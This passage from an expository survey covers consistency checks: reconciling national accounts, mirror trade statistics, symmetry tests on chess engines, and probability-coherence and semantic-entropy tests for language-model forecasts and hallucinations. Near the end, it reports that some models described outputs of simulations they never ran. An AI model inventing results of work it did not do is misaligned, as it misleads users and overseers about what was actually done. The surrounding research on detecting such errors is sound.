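Real accounts involve thousands of figures, and balancing them long required too much arithmetic to be practical. *Balancing the National Accounts* (1991), a comment on British work of the time, suggests that balanced accounts would have become routine if statisticians had been able to do the computing in 1942. By the 1980s the computing was possible, and Barker, van der Ploeg and Weale (1984) reconciled 262 linked accounts for 1975 in *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom*. Computing is no longer an obstacle. *Uncertainty and automatic balancing of national accounts with a Swedish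 application* describes a trial at Statistics Sweden in which the software adjusted about 4,600 figures in under a second.

### Removing a gap without explaining it

Reconciliation is easy to confuse with detection because both start from the same residual. Suppose spending in the example had come to 1,080 instead of 1,020. The gap would be 80, or 3.6 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 3,000 cases. One of the figures is probably wrong, but the formula still returns 1,064 for both. A reader who sees only the final tables can't tell that the figures behind 1,064 were in serious conflict, while those behind 1,016 agreed reasonably well.

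Balanced accounts look more trustworthy than unbalanced ones, and usually are if all the errors are random, but balancing also removes the visible evidence of error. Rescaling a forecaster's probabilities so that they add up to one has the same effect. An office that wants to find gross errors therefore has to test the residuals before it reconciles the figures, and keep the original figures afterwards.

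Some balancing is manual. Statistics Sweden's staff usually spend about two months comparing the supply and use of 400 product groups, investigating the differences and correcting figures, before a formula removes the remaining differences. In the accounts for 2014, total supply exceeded total use by 60 billion kronor on 9 May 2016 and by only 1.7 billion on 2 June. By 20 June, use exceeded supply by 4.5 billion. The total gap had grown since 2 June, but the gaps for individual products had shrunk, so the small total in early June must have been partly due to errors that cancelled out.

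### Publishing the discrepancy or balancing it away

Rassier explains that the international rules for national accounts allow two treatments of a discrepancy. A statistical office may publish it as a separate line, next to whichever total it thinks is less accurate, so that users learn something about the reliability of the data. Or it may use the many constraints in the accounts to judge where the errors probably lie, and change the figures there. The United States publishes the discrepancy on the income side, because the income data need more adjustment. The United Kingdom largely removes it by adjusting the figures. *Reconciling the System of U.S. Accounts* (Baoline Chen, 2010) lists the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada among the few countries that publish a reconciled annual figure, which they obtain by averaging estimates of production, spending and income.

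Outsiders can look for the cause of a gap between two totals only if the gap is published. In 2022 a writer at the economics newsletter The Overshoot traced the American discrepancy to the wage figures and found what he called a compelling case that the bureau was overstating private-sector wages. Correcting the figures would have explained much of the gap, although it raised new questions.

However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Kurt Lunsford's *The Discrepancy Between Expenditure- and Income-Side Estimates of US Output* (Cleveland Fed, 2023) examines 27 years of American figures. For the first quarter of 2022, income initially exceeded spending by 3.4%. Three months later the bureau had cut the gap to 1.1%, mostly by revising growth in 2020 and 2021. That reduction was unusual. Between 1995 and 2020, revision narrowed the gap in 57 of 102 quarters, hardly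 more than the 51 expected by chance, and the average size of the gap did not change. A large initial gap also did not predict a large later one.

The direction of the gap was somewhat more informative. When the first estimate of income was higher than that of spending, the bureau later tended to raise its estimates of past spending growth. Lunsford found no such pattern in income before 2021. The link with spending is weak (the slope is 1.8 standard errors from zero in the data up to 2020), but it is a reason to doubt that the errors are mainly on the income side, where the bureau records the gap.

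One reason to balance the accounts is that users need consistent figures. A finance ministry can't plan a budget around two growth rates, and a model that traces how one industry's sales become another's costs needs tables that add up. Barker and his co-authors balanced the British accounts to provide data for such a model. Balancing can also improve the data itself if the accountants investigate the gaps as they go, because constraints on single products and industries give much more information about where an error lies than one gap between two totals.

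An office can get most of the benefits of both reconciling its figures and showing where they disagree. The American bureau has published an average of its two measures since 2015 and still shows them separately. An office that balances in detail could likewise publish its initial estimates and the adjustment it made to each, so that users could test the gaps themselves.

### A simulated economy with known answers

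Nobody knows the true output of a real economy, so nobody can check directly whether balancing brings the figures closer to it. *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts* (Egginton, 1990), a Bank of England discussion paper, used simulated errors instead. Egginton made British data for 1979 to 1988 consistent and treated the result as the true accounts. He then added random errors, with a standard deviation of 5% of each figure's average value, and balanced the faulty figures. He repeated this 500 times with new random errors. In half of the experiments he also added a bias, which stayed the same in all 500 runs.

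He compared three sources of weights. In what he calls the subjective approach, the simulated accountants knew the variance of each figure's random error, which he admits is highly unlikely in practice. The other two approaches estimated the weights from the data. One removed a smooth trend from each series, the other removed the influence of known causes of bias, and both then measured the variation that remained. That variation includes genuine economic fluctuations, but these satisfy the accounting identities and so should drop out of the formula.

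For each of 69 quantities, Egginton tested whether the average balanced figure differed from the truth by more than chance would explain. The table gives the number that passed.

| Source of the weights | Random errors only | Random errors and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Known error variances | 69 | 9 |
| Variation around a trend | 26 | 8 |
| Variation left after regression | 32 | 5 |

With bias present, every method failed for nearly all the quantities. On average, an extra £1 million of bias in a figure added between £0.97 million and £1.03 million to its error after balancing, so balancing removed essentially none of the bias. The small number of constraints partly explains this, since 13 constraints on 64 variables leave 51 independent patterns of error undetectable. Egginton also tried estimating the bias and subtracting it before balancing, but this raised the number of passes only from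 5 to 12.

The perfect score in the first column is weak evidence that the weights were good because, as Egginton points out, any fixed set of weights gives the right answer on average if the errors average zero. Good weights reduce the scatter from one run to the next, and here they cut the standard deviation of the income measure of GDP by about half, from roughly £3.5 billion to £1.7 billion. The other two approaches did worse partly because they recalculated the weights from each new set of faulty data, which let the errors influence the weights.

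Egginton nevertheless recommends the trend method. He expects real data to contain bias, and all three methods then perform about equally badly, but the trend method needs the fewest resources. A statistical office might at least use its adjustments to identify which surveys to improve. His experiment covers one small set of accounts and one invented pattern of bias, so the exact scores would not apply to another country. The methods would probably still fail to remove bias there, because any large set of accounts has far more figures than constraints.

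### Spreading the American gap over 65 industries

Chen's study at the American bureau shows with real figures how much the weights matter. In 2002, spending came to $10,672 billion and income to $10,491 billion, a gap of $181 billion (1.7%). Chen wanted to find out which industries and kinds of spending the gap came from. In an earlier study of the 1997 accounts, *A Balanced System of Industry Accounts for the U.S.* (2006), she had held the spending figures fixed, so all the adjustment had to be made on the income side. This time she allowed all the figures to change. The system had about 10,000 figures and 134 constraints, one for each of 65 industries and 69 groups of products.

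She ran the reconciliation with three sets of weights. One used the estimated variances, as the theory requires. Another used standard errors, which narrow the differences in reliability between figures. The last ignored reliability and in effect assumed the same percentage error in every figure. All three produced accounts that balance exactly (amounts in billions of dollars):

| Weights | Added to income | Taken from spending | Reconciled GDP |
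|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 166.5 | 14.8 | 10,657 |
| Standard errors | 138.1 | 43.2 | 10,629 |
| Same percentage error | 102.6 | 78.7 | 10,593 |

The choice of weights alone changes estimated GDP by $64 billion. It also determines whether accountants attribute nearly all of the discrepancy to errors in the income figures or little more than half.

Within a single industry the differences can be larger. Makers of computers and electronics had sales of $354 billion, but their purchases from other industries and the incomes they generated added up to only $268 billion. The gap of $86 billion, or 24% of sales, suggests a problem in this industry's data whichever weights are used, but the industry constraint can't show which of the three figures is wrong. With either set of reliability weights, purchases are adjusted most, rising from $198 billion to $268 billion with variances and to $275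 billion with standard errors. Income rises from $69 billion to $85 billion with variances but hardly changes with standard errors, which cut sales by about $10 billion instead. Oil refining had a gap of $31 billion in the other direction, so the two partly cancelled in the national total.

Chen also tested whether the initial figures were unbiased, using the same statistic as the engineers' global test. It came to 159.9 with 134 constraints. The test's p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large, which is about 0.063, so the figures narrowly pass at the usual 5% level. Chen instead reports 0.937, the probability of a smaller statistic, which as a p-value would suggest much closer agreement.

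Chen concludes that the method traces the discrepancy to its sources. In a case like computers, the constraints themselves support this conclusion, at least for identifying the industry. How the discrepancy is divided between income and spending depends much more on the weights, and there is no ground truth to show which set of weights is best.

### Who decides how reliable a figure is?

The main objection to the method is that the weights are often a matter of opinion. Stone and his co-authors accepted this from the start, and suggested that experienced analysts could set margins of error by judgement where no standard errors existed. Later British studies relied on a 1968 guide that sorted figures into three classes, with errors of less than 3%, 3% to 10%, and more than 10%. According to Egginton, the economist Martin Weale later found that such ratings could be inconsistent, since the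 margin Stone had assigned to total spending did not match the margin implied by its components.

Chen's weights also depend partly on judgement. She treated data from the five-yearly Economic Census as exact because they have no sampling error, although businesses can misreport in a census too. For the corrections that bureau staff make to the raw data, she multiplied the average percentage error of the relevant surveys by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, according to a grade that analysts had given each item.

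Specialists with the same data disagree about how to weight the two American totals, spending and income. Rassier cites Greenaway-McGrevy (2011), who would give spending about 60% of the weight, Nalewaik (2010), who suggests equal weights, and Fixler and Nalewaik (2009), who favour income. Part of the dispute is about why estimated income growth varies more than estimated spending growth. Income deserves less weight if the extra variation is noise, but more if it is real information about booms and recessions that the spending surveys miss.

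Defenders can reply that refusing to judge the figures still treats them all as equally reliable. That is a strong claim, and usually a false one. In the example at the start of this section, a plain average was less accurate than the better of the two figures. But bad weights can do more damage than equal ones. If the accountant swapped the two standard errors, the reconciled figure would be 1,004, and the formula would still give a standard error of 8.9 when the true one was 16.1.

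A better reply is that offices can make their judgements explicit and open to correction. Feinstein and Thomas argue in *A Plea for Errors* that every historical data series should come with a formal margin of error, and they show how to build one from judgements about the series' components. In the Swedish trial, the statisticians began with the sampling errors of their own surveys. A panel of experts then estimated the errors from other sources, such as non-response and processing mistakes, one source at a time. For the total output of wholesalers, the sampling error was 0.2% and the full uncertainty 0.7%, so most of the estimated uncertainty still came from judgement.

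Writing the weights down still gave the staff a specific claim to argue about and let anyone repeat the calculation with different weights. Late in the process, Sweden's accountants customarily adjusted mainly output and the goods and services that industries buy from one another, because they considered these figures unreliable. The new estimates suggested that each industry's total purchases were fairly reliable and that household spending, exports and investment were often less so. This doesn't prove the custom wrong, since there was no true GDP figure to compare with.

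It would also help if the results did not depend much on the weights. When Egginton doubled the assumed error of the income measure of GDP, the scatter of the balanced figures barely changed, which suggests that a mistake in a single weight may do little harm. But when Chen changed all the weights at once, her results changed a great deal. Barker and his co-authors also found large differences between results using weights based on their judgements and results using weights based only on size. An office can test this by balancing its own figures with several plausible sets of weights, and can publish the range of results.

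### Gaps need independent sources

No choice of weights helps if both estimates leave out the same thing. Suppose a gardener does £5,000 of work for cash and doesn't declare it on a tax return, and the householders don't mention it in a spending survey. The estimates of spending and income are both £5,000 too low, so they still agree. This error is undetectable, and the whole informal economy can be missed in the same way. If the householders do report the payment, estimated spending exceeds estimated income by £5,000 and the omission becomes detectable.

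Statisticians need data from outside the balance to find activity that is missing from both sides. For unreported business income, BEA (2011) lists tax audits and studies that match individual records from different agencies. These give the bureau some information from people who did not want to provide it, but the bureau calls the resulting estimates imprecise.

Foreign trade offers a better chance of catching false reports, because the exporting country's customs office records each shipment when it leaves and the importing country's office records it again when it arrives. Economists call these paired records *mirror trade statistics*. An importer who wants to avoid a tariff has a reason to understate the value of the goods, but the exporter, who reports to a different government, usually has no such reason.

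Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and took the shortfall in China's figures as a measure of evasion. Each additional percentage point of Chinese tax on a product was associated with about 3% more evasion. The shortfall was also larger when similar products carried a lower tax, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as those products.

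A gap for one product would prove little, because import values normally include freight and insurance while export values do not, and goods that pass through a third place can be recorded under the wrong country. But these differences have no obvious reason to grow with the tax rate, so the pattern across products is much better evidence than any single gap. The method cannot detect a shipment that smugglers hide from both customs offices, because it is missing from both records.

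Shared errors weaken a check between two estimates because they shrink the gap without making either estimate more accurate. If two estimates each have a standard error of 20 and their errors are independent, they typically differ by about 28. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the estimates typically differ by only about 9, but their average has a standard error of 19.5. Agreement between two sources is therefore evidence of accuracy only to the extent that their errors are independent.

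The American totals are fairly but not completely independent. According to BEA, the spending data come mainly from Census Bureau surveys, while the income data come mainly from administrative records that other agencies collect for their own purposes. The sources that BEA (2026) lists for its latest annual update still include both Census surveys and tax statistics. But to compare the totals adjusted for inflation, Lunsford divides both by the same price index. If the index understates inflation, real spending and real income are too high by the same percentage, so the percentage gap between them does not change.

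Accountants can also remove the independence between the two estimates. Rassier notes that the bureau could calculate profits as total spending minus all other incomes, instead of collecting figures from businesses. The discrepancy would then be zero in every quarter, and any error in spending or wages would carry over into profits without showing up as a discrepancy.

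## Probability and symmetry rules for judgements nobody can yet check

The strongest chess programs play far better than any human, so no human can tell whether they have rated a difficult position correctly. But the rules of chess require some positions to have equal ratings, just as accounting definitions require total spending to equal total income. The laws of probability also constrain forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

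### Symmetries in chess

Fluri and colleagues checked four rules on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the likely result, so the ratings before and after must agree. Making the move that Leela recommends should not change the rating either, because the rating already assumes best play by both sides. If White and Black swap positions, the player to move has the same prospects as before, so the rating should stay the same. And if a position has no pawns and neither king can castle, the rules of chess treat all sides of the board alike, so rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.

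They used 400,000 positions from master-level games for the first three rules. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 of them at random for the last rule. The table shows how often two ratings that should agree differed by more than each threshold.

| Rule | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
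| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Large failures were rare, but turning or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In each case at least one of the two ratings was badly wrong. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

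Small failures are weaker evidence of error because ratings naturally drift a little as a game approaches its end, so the recommended-move rule is not quite exact. The random positions without pawns are unlike those in ordinary games, so the 20.2% figure does not describe Leela's normal play.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. In these tests it examined 400 possible continuations before giving a rating. Raising this eightfold, to 3,200, reduced failures of the recommended-move rule by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and 6.6 at the 0.25 threshold.

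Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. They started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose rating changed most when they turned the board by 180 degrees, and combined and altered these over up to 20 generations. With Leela set to 1,600 continuations, this directed search found rating differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, against 0.01% for random sampling. Two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The directed search did no better than random sampling at the 0.1 threshold, and at 0.05 it found fewer failures (8.9% against 15.0%). It is therefore useful for finding serious faults, but its failure rates don't measure how often the program goes wrong in general.

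Stockfish, another leading program, also broke all four rules. Fluri and colleagues tested one version that rates positions with a neural network and one that uses a formula written by experts, setting both to play about as well as Leela. The two versions still differed greatly in consistency. Swapping the sides changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions with the network and 1.4% with the formula. The formula version needed far more search to reach the same strength, and with equal search it was no more consistent than the network version.

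This appears to be the first large demonstration that consistency checks can find errors in a program stronger than any human without a better judge. Earlier tests of Go programs relied on a person or a stronger program to decide which boards were equivalent. Most later work has tested language models' forecasts, as Fluri and colleagues also did. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of pairs made up of a question and its negation, compared with 53% for the older GPT-3.5. On Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the rates were 59% for GPT-4 and 69% for GPT-3.5, so the newer model improved much less on the harder rule.

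### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to ten rules and a common way of scoring them. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it will not. If the forecaster will trade at those prices, someone can sell it one ticket for 50p that pays £1 if the event happens and another for 60p that pays £1 if it does not. The seller collects £1.10 and pays out £1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*.

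If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat this without limit, so the total profit would not measure anything. Paleka and colleagues instead assume a market in which prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b makes a profit of ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not. Their *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

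In the example, the trader's best choice is to move the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to one. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it does not happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way. For any forecasts p for an event and q for its negation, the measure is

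V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and −2 ln 0.995 is again about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count any value of 0.01 or more as a violation.

The arbitrage measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of one by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but their arbitrage measure is 0.057, more than five times as large. The 0.89 forecast implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, while the 0.01 forecast puts that chance at 1%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer.

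They also divide the residual by a standard deviation, as the engineers' nodal test does. They use the standard deviation expected from a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and counts how often each event occurs. By this measure, the 0.5 and 0.6 pair is about 2.9 standard deviations out, just over the threshold of 2.58. The figure of 400 sets how strict the test is, and it is an assumption rather than an estimate from any model's actual errors.

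### Ten rules and later accuracy

To test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues used questions whose answers became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. For each rule, they built 500 groups of related questions from these and asked the forecaster each question separately. The forecasters were eight language models, most tested both with and without written reasoning.

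The accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. In the table, p(A) is the forecast for event A, and the last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Condition | Forecasting sites | News |
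|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | p(A and B) is no more than p(A) or p(B), and no less than p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | p(A or B) is no less than p(A) or p(B), and no more than p(A) + p(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
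| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional rules did best, although only one correlation was above 0.9. The and-or and or rules carried little information, and the correlation for negation changed sign between the two sets of questions. With the second measure, the correlations for all ten rules together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

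These figures are imprecise because the comparison included at most 14 forecasters. For a correlation of 0.62 among 14 cases, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.87. Several forecasters were the same model with and without reasoning, so the cases are not fully independent. General ability explains part of the link, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a standard knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, only a little lower than the arbitrage measure's 0.62 and 0.49.

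A correlation across forecasters is also weak evidence about any single forecast. It compares averages, so it may help someone choose between two forecasters before the outcomes are known. The study did not compare accuracy question by question, so it does not show that a forecaster's inconsistent answers are the ones it gets wrong. Cho and colleagues did compare answer by answer, on language tasks, and found that a violation hardly helped to tell whether the original answer was wrong.

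Even models that reasoned at length were inconsistent. On the forecasting-site questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models in 2024, broke the "and" rule in 24% of cases, the negation rule in 58% and the "and-or" rule in 65%.

### Adjusting forecasts until they agree

The trader's best prices are a set of consistent forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to return them. It takes a question, writes a related one such as its negation, asks the underlying model both, and gives the adjusted answer to the original question. For the 0.5 and 0.6 pair it would answer 0.449. It can repeat the process on its adjusted answers, and the researchers tried up to four rounds with the small model GPT-4o-mini, using the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules.

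The adjusted forecaster became more consistent on the rules it had used, most of all on negation. It did not reliably become more consistent on the other rules or more accurate in its forecasts. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule from 59% to 69%. The Bayes' rule change could be chance, because the test had only 51 groups of questions.

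The lack of any gain in accuracy is consistent with Predd and colleagues' proof that some coherent forecast always scores better than an incoherent one, because the proof concerns the total score over all the answers. In the example, if the event happens, moving its probability from 0.5 to 0.449 makes that answer worse. The answer about the negation improves by slightly more, but ArbitrageForecaster discards it. The guaranteed gain is also only as large as the violation, which is often tiny.

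Adjustment can help when the violations are large and every adjusted answer counts. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems that send different parts of a problem to different models. He made each model's own forecasts coherent, then drew each answer in a group at random from one of four small or mid-sized models. The combined answers broke the laws of probability in 33% of groups for the "and" rule, 66% for negation and 94% for lists in which exactly one outcome must occur. In another test, four forecasts of which sector would produce the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026 added up to 250%.

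Kotawala then moved each group to the nearest coherent set of forecasts. The Brier score improved by 0.0137 for negation, 0.0076 for the "and" rule, and 0.0048 for the lists. The gains came mainly from the quarter of groups with the largest residuals, while the half with the smallest showed no measurable gain. The score got worse by 0.0027 for the "or" rule, which may be chance. This adjustment cannot increase the total squared error if the recorded outcomes obey the rule, so Kotawala suspects that a few records are wrong, for example with "A or B" marked false although A was marked true.

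### Newer forecasters

Training a model to forecast more accurately can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies Paleka and colleagues' checks to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on forecasting questions. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the AND rule, but violations of the negation rule increased. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live events that includes consistency scores for mutually exclusive outcomes and for chains of outcomes in which each implies the next.

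*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges. They asked about each of the 14 events that can be formed from these ranges, excluding the impossible and the certain event, in a separate conversation. This let them test the 14 answers against every constraint that the laws of probability impose, instead of a selection.

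Their measure is the guaranteed profit per unit staked at fixed prices. It also equals the smallest amount such that moving each answer by no more than that amount can make the whole set coherent. In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a return in the range just below zero, 38.33% to the range just above, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The two parts add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the combined figure. Raising each part and lowering the combined figure by about 1.11 points closes the gap, so the measure is 0.0111.

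The average ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 models, run at their providers' default settings, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B despite being newer. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports Paleka and colleagues' finding, although the test covers only stock returns and the outcomes may have been in some models' training data.

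Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the question significantly increased measured incoherence, and a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70% had one of the largest effects. Relevant information could also reduce coherence, as it did when Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a news headline.

Asking all 14 questions in one conversation removed almost all of the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same effect for questions about future events, using 30 scenarios and three models. When related questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios showed a violation for nearly every combination of model and rule. Asking them in one conversation reduced violations to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4.

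A user who needs figures that add up should therefore ask for them together, but a tester looking for errors should ask for them separately, because a model with its first answer in context can produce a second that fits it. After answering 70% for an event, it can answer 30% for the negation without estimating the probability again. In national accounts, calculating profits as total spending minus all other incomes similarly brings the statistical discrepancy to zero and hides any mistake in the spending figures.

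Using better models has not removed the problem when the answers come from several models. Kotawala repeated his test on lists of outcomes with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off. The average residual was 39% smaller, but 98% of the groups still broke the rule.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest constraint is that the same question should get the same answer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a tester can ask a question ten times and compare the answers. Suppose a model gives one date for a battle six times, a second date three times and a third date once. Only one date can be right, so at least four of the ten answers are wrong.

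*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed, turns this into a score. Counting different strings of words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore uses another language model to judge whether two answers imply each other, and groups those that do. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula, in which pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

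H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten with ten different meanings score ln 10, or 2.30. The dates in the example, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, score 0.90. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) justifies the score on the grounds that an uncertain model tends to give answers with different meanings, while a confident one keeps giving answers with the same meaning.

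A high semantic entropy score is a good sign of arbitrary errors, where the model has no settled answer and picks one at random. It is weaker evidence when a question has several good answers, or when two answers differ only in detail, such as "1815" and "June 1815". A low score shows only that the model has a settled answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a model that was asked to divide a third by a half. The right answer is two-thirds, but the model repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6, so the semantic entropy was zero.

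*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes *self-consistent errors*, and counts a wrong answer as one only if 15 further answers drawn at random all have the same meaning. Their frequency depends on the model and the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3 8B, gave identical answers in all ten attempts for about 12% of its errors on a reading-comprehension test. Including errors repeated in different words would raise this figure. But some apparent misses are grading faults. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty* lists cases in which the reference answer was wrong or the grader failed to recognise a correct reply.

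Later work has reduced the computation that semantic entropy requires and applied it to smaller units of text. *Semantic entropy probes* estimate the score from a model's internal activity, without drawing many answers. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), this lowers precision by about 10%. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores single claims by drawing 25 answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Neither change helps detect mistakes that the model repeats across answers. Even a perfect probe would give such a mistake the same low score as the full method does.

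*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes making repeated errors visible by training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain, the opposite of rewarding the majority answer in training. This could help if the model gives some weight to an alternative that ordinary sampling rarely produces, but not if it confidently holds a false belief.

Another option is to reword the question and compare the answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur whatever the wording. The comparison can detect an error that disappears, and the correct answer shows that the model didn't need new information to get the question right. Errors that recur go undetected because the answers agree.

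Probability rules can catch some errors that repeating a question misses. If a model makes the same error every time, comparing its repeated answers will not reveal it, but the error may still break a rule that links different questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of its answers were the same every time, yet those stable answers were often incoherent with one another. Fluri and colleagues likewise found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

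### Two forecasters that pass

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation rule. Paleka and colleagues mention that it also passes the paraphrase and expected-evidence rules, and checking the rest of their list shows that it passes seven of the ten rules in total.

The forecaster fails only the but rule and the two conditional rules. The conditional rule requires p(A) × p(B given A) to equal p(A and B), but the forecaster answers 0.5 for p(A and B) when the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The arbitrage measure for these answers is 0.069, about seven times the threshold. On the news questions, these three rules also had the highest correlations with accuracy. This may be because models often hedge with a moderate probability when they know little, and such answers tend to pass the other rules. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since the but rule did poorly on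 the forecasting-site questions.

A tester can therefore catch the 50% forecaster by choosing better rules. Asking for the chances of three candidates for one seat would be enough, since the answers would add up to 150%. A similar gap in the chess rules is harder to close. A program that rated every position as a draw would satisfy all four rules, and adding more symmetries would not expose it, because a symmetry only requires two ratings to agree.

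Better consistency rules cannot detect a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly coherent but describe a false world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation still add up to one, and they satisfy the conditional rules and every other law of probability. The forecaster can answer any number of related questions consistently by working out what would be true in that imaginary world.

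This follows from Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution produces all of them. The distribution need not resemble the real world. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's answers pass the full test, no other test of rationality on the same answers can reject them. But the beliefs behind the answers "could be terrible", so he recommends using such tests alongside other evidence.

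In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the probabilities of the four ranges determine all 14 answers. Those four must add up to one, so only three can vary freely, which leaves 11 independent constraints on the 14 answers. That is far more redundancy than most chemical plants have, and it makes arbitrary mistakes easy to detect. But any error that moves the forecaster from one coherent set of probabilities to another is undetectable, and there are three independent ways to make one. Adding more events built from the same four ranges would not reduce that number.

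Real forecasters are rarely so perfectly wrong. Paleka and colleagues expect that it is difficult to satisfy many different rules without a consistent model of the world, which may be why the more consistent systems tested so far have tended to be more accurate. An AI model's picture of the world could still be consistent but wrong in places, for instance because its training data ended before an important event. Its forecasts about everything that depends on that event could then be wrong in the same direction and still be consistent with each other.

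Coherent but false answers can be detected when some of the quantities are known. Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and told the models how likely each class was at the start and how its members would behave in six experiments. Bayes' rule then allows only one answer after each result. The models came very close to the right probabilities only when they could reason before answering. In a harder version that had no exact formula, some models reported the output of simulations they had never run. Such invented probabilities can still add up to one, but they do not match the answer calculated from the supplied figures. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the right answer.

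## Accounting and physical identities in AI output, and books forced to balance

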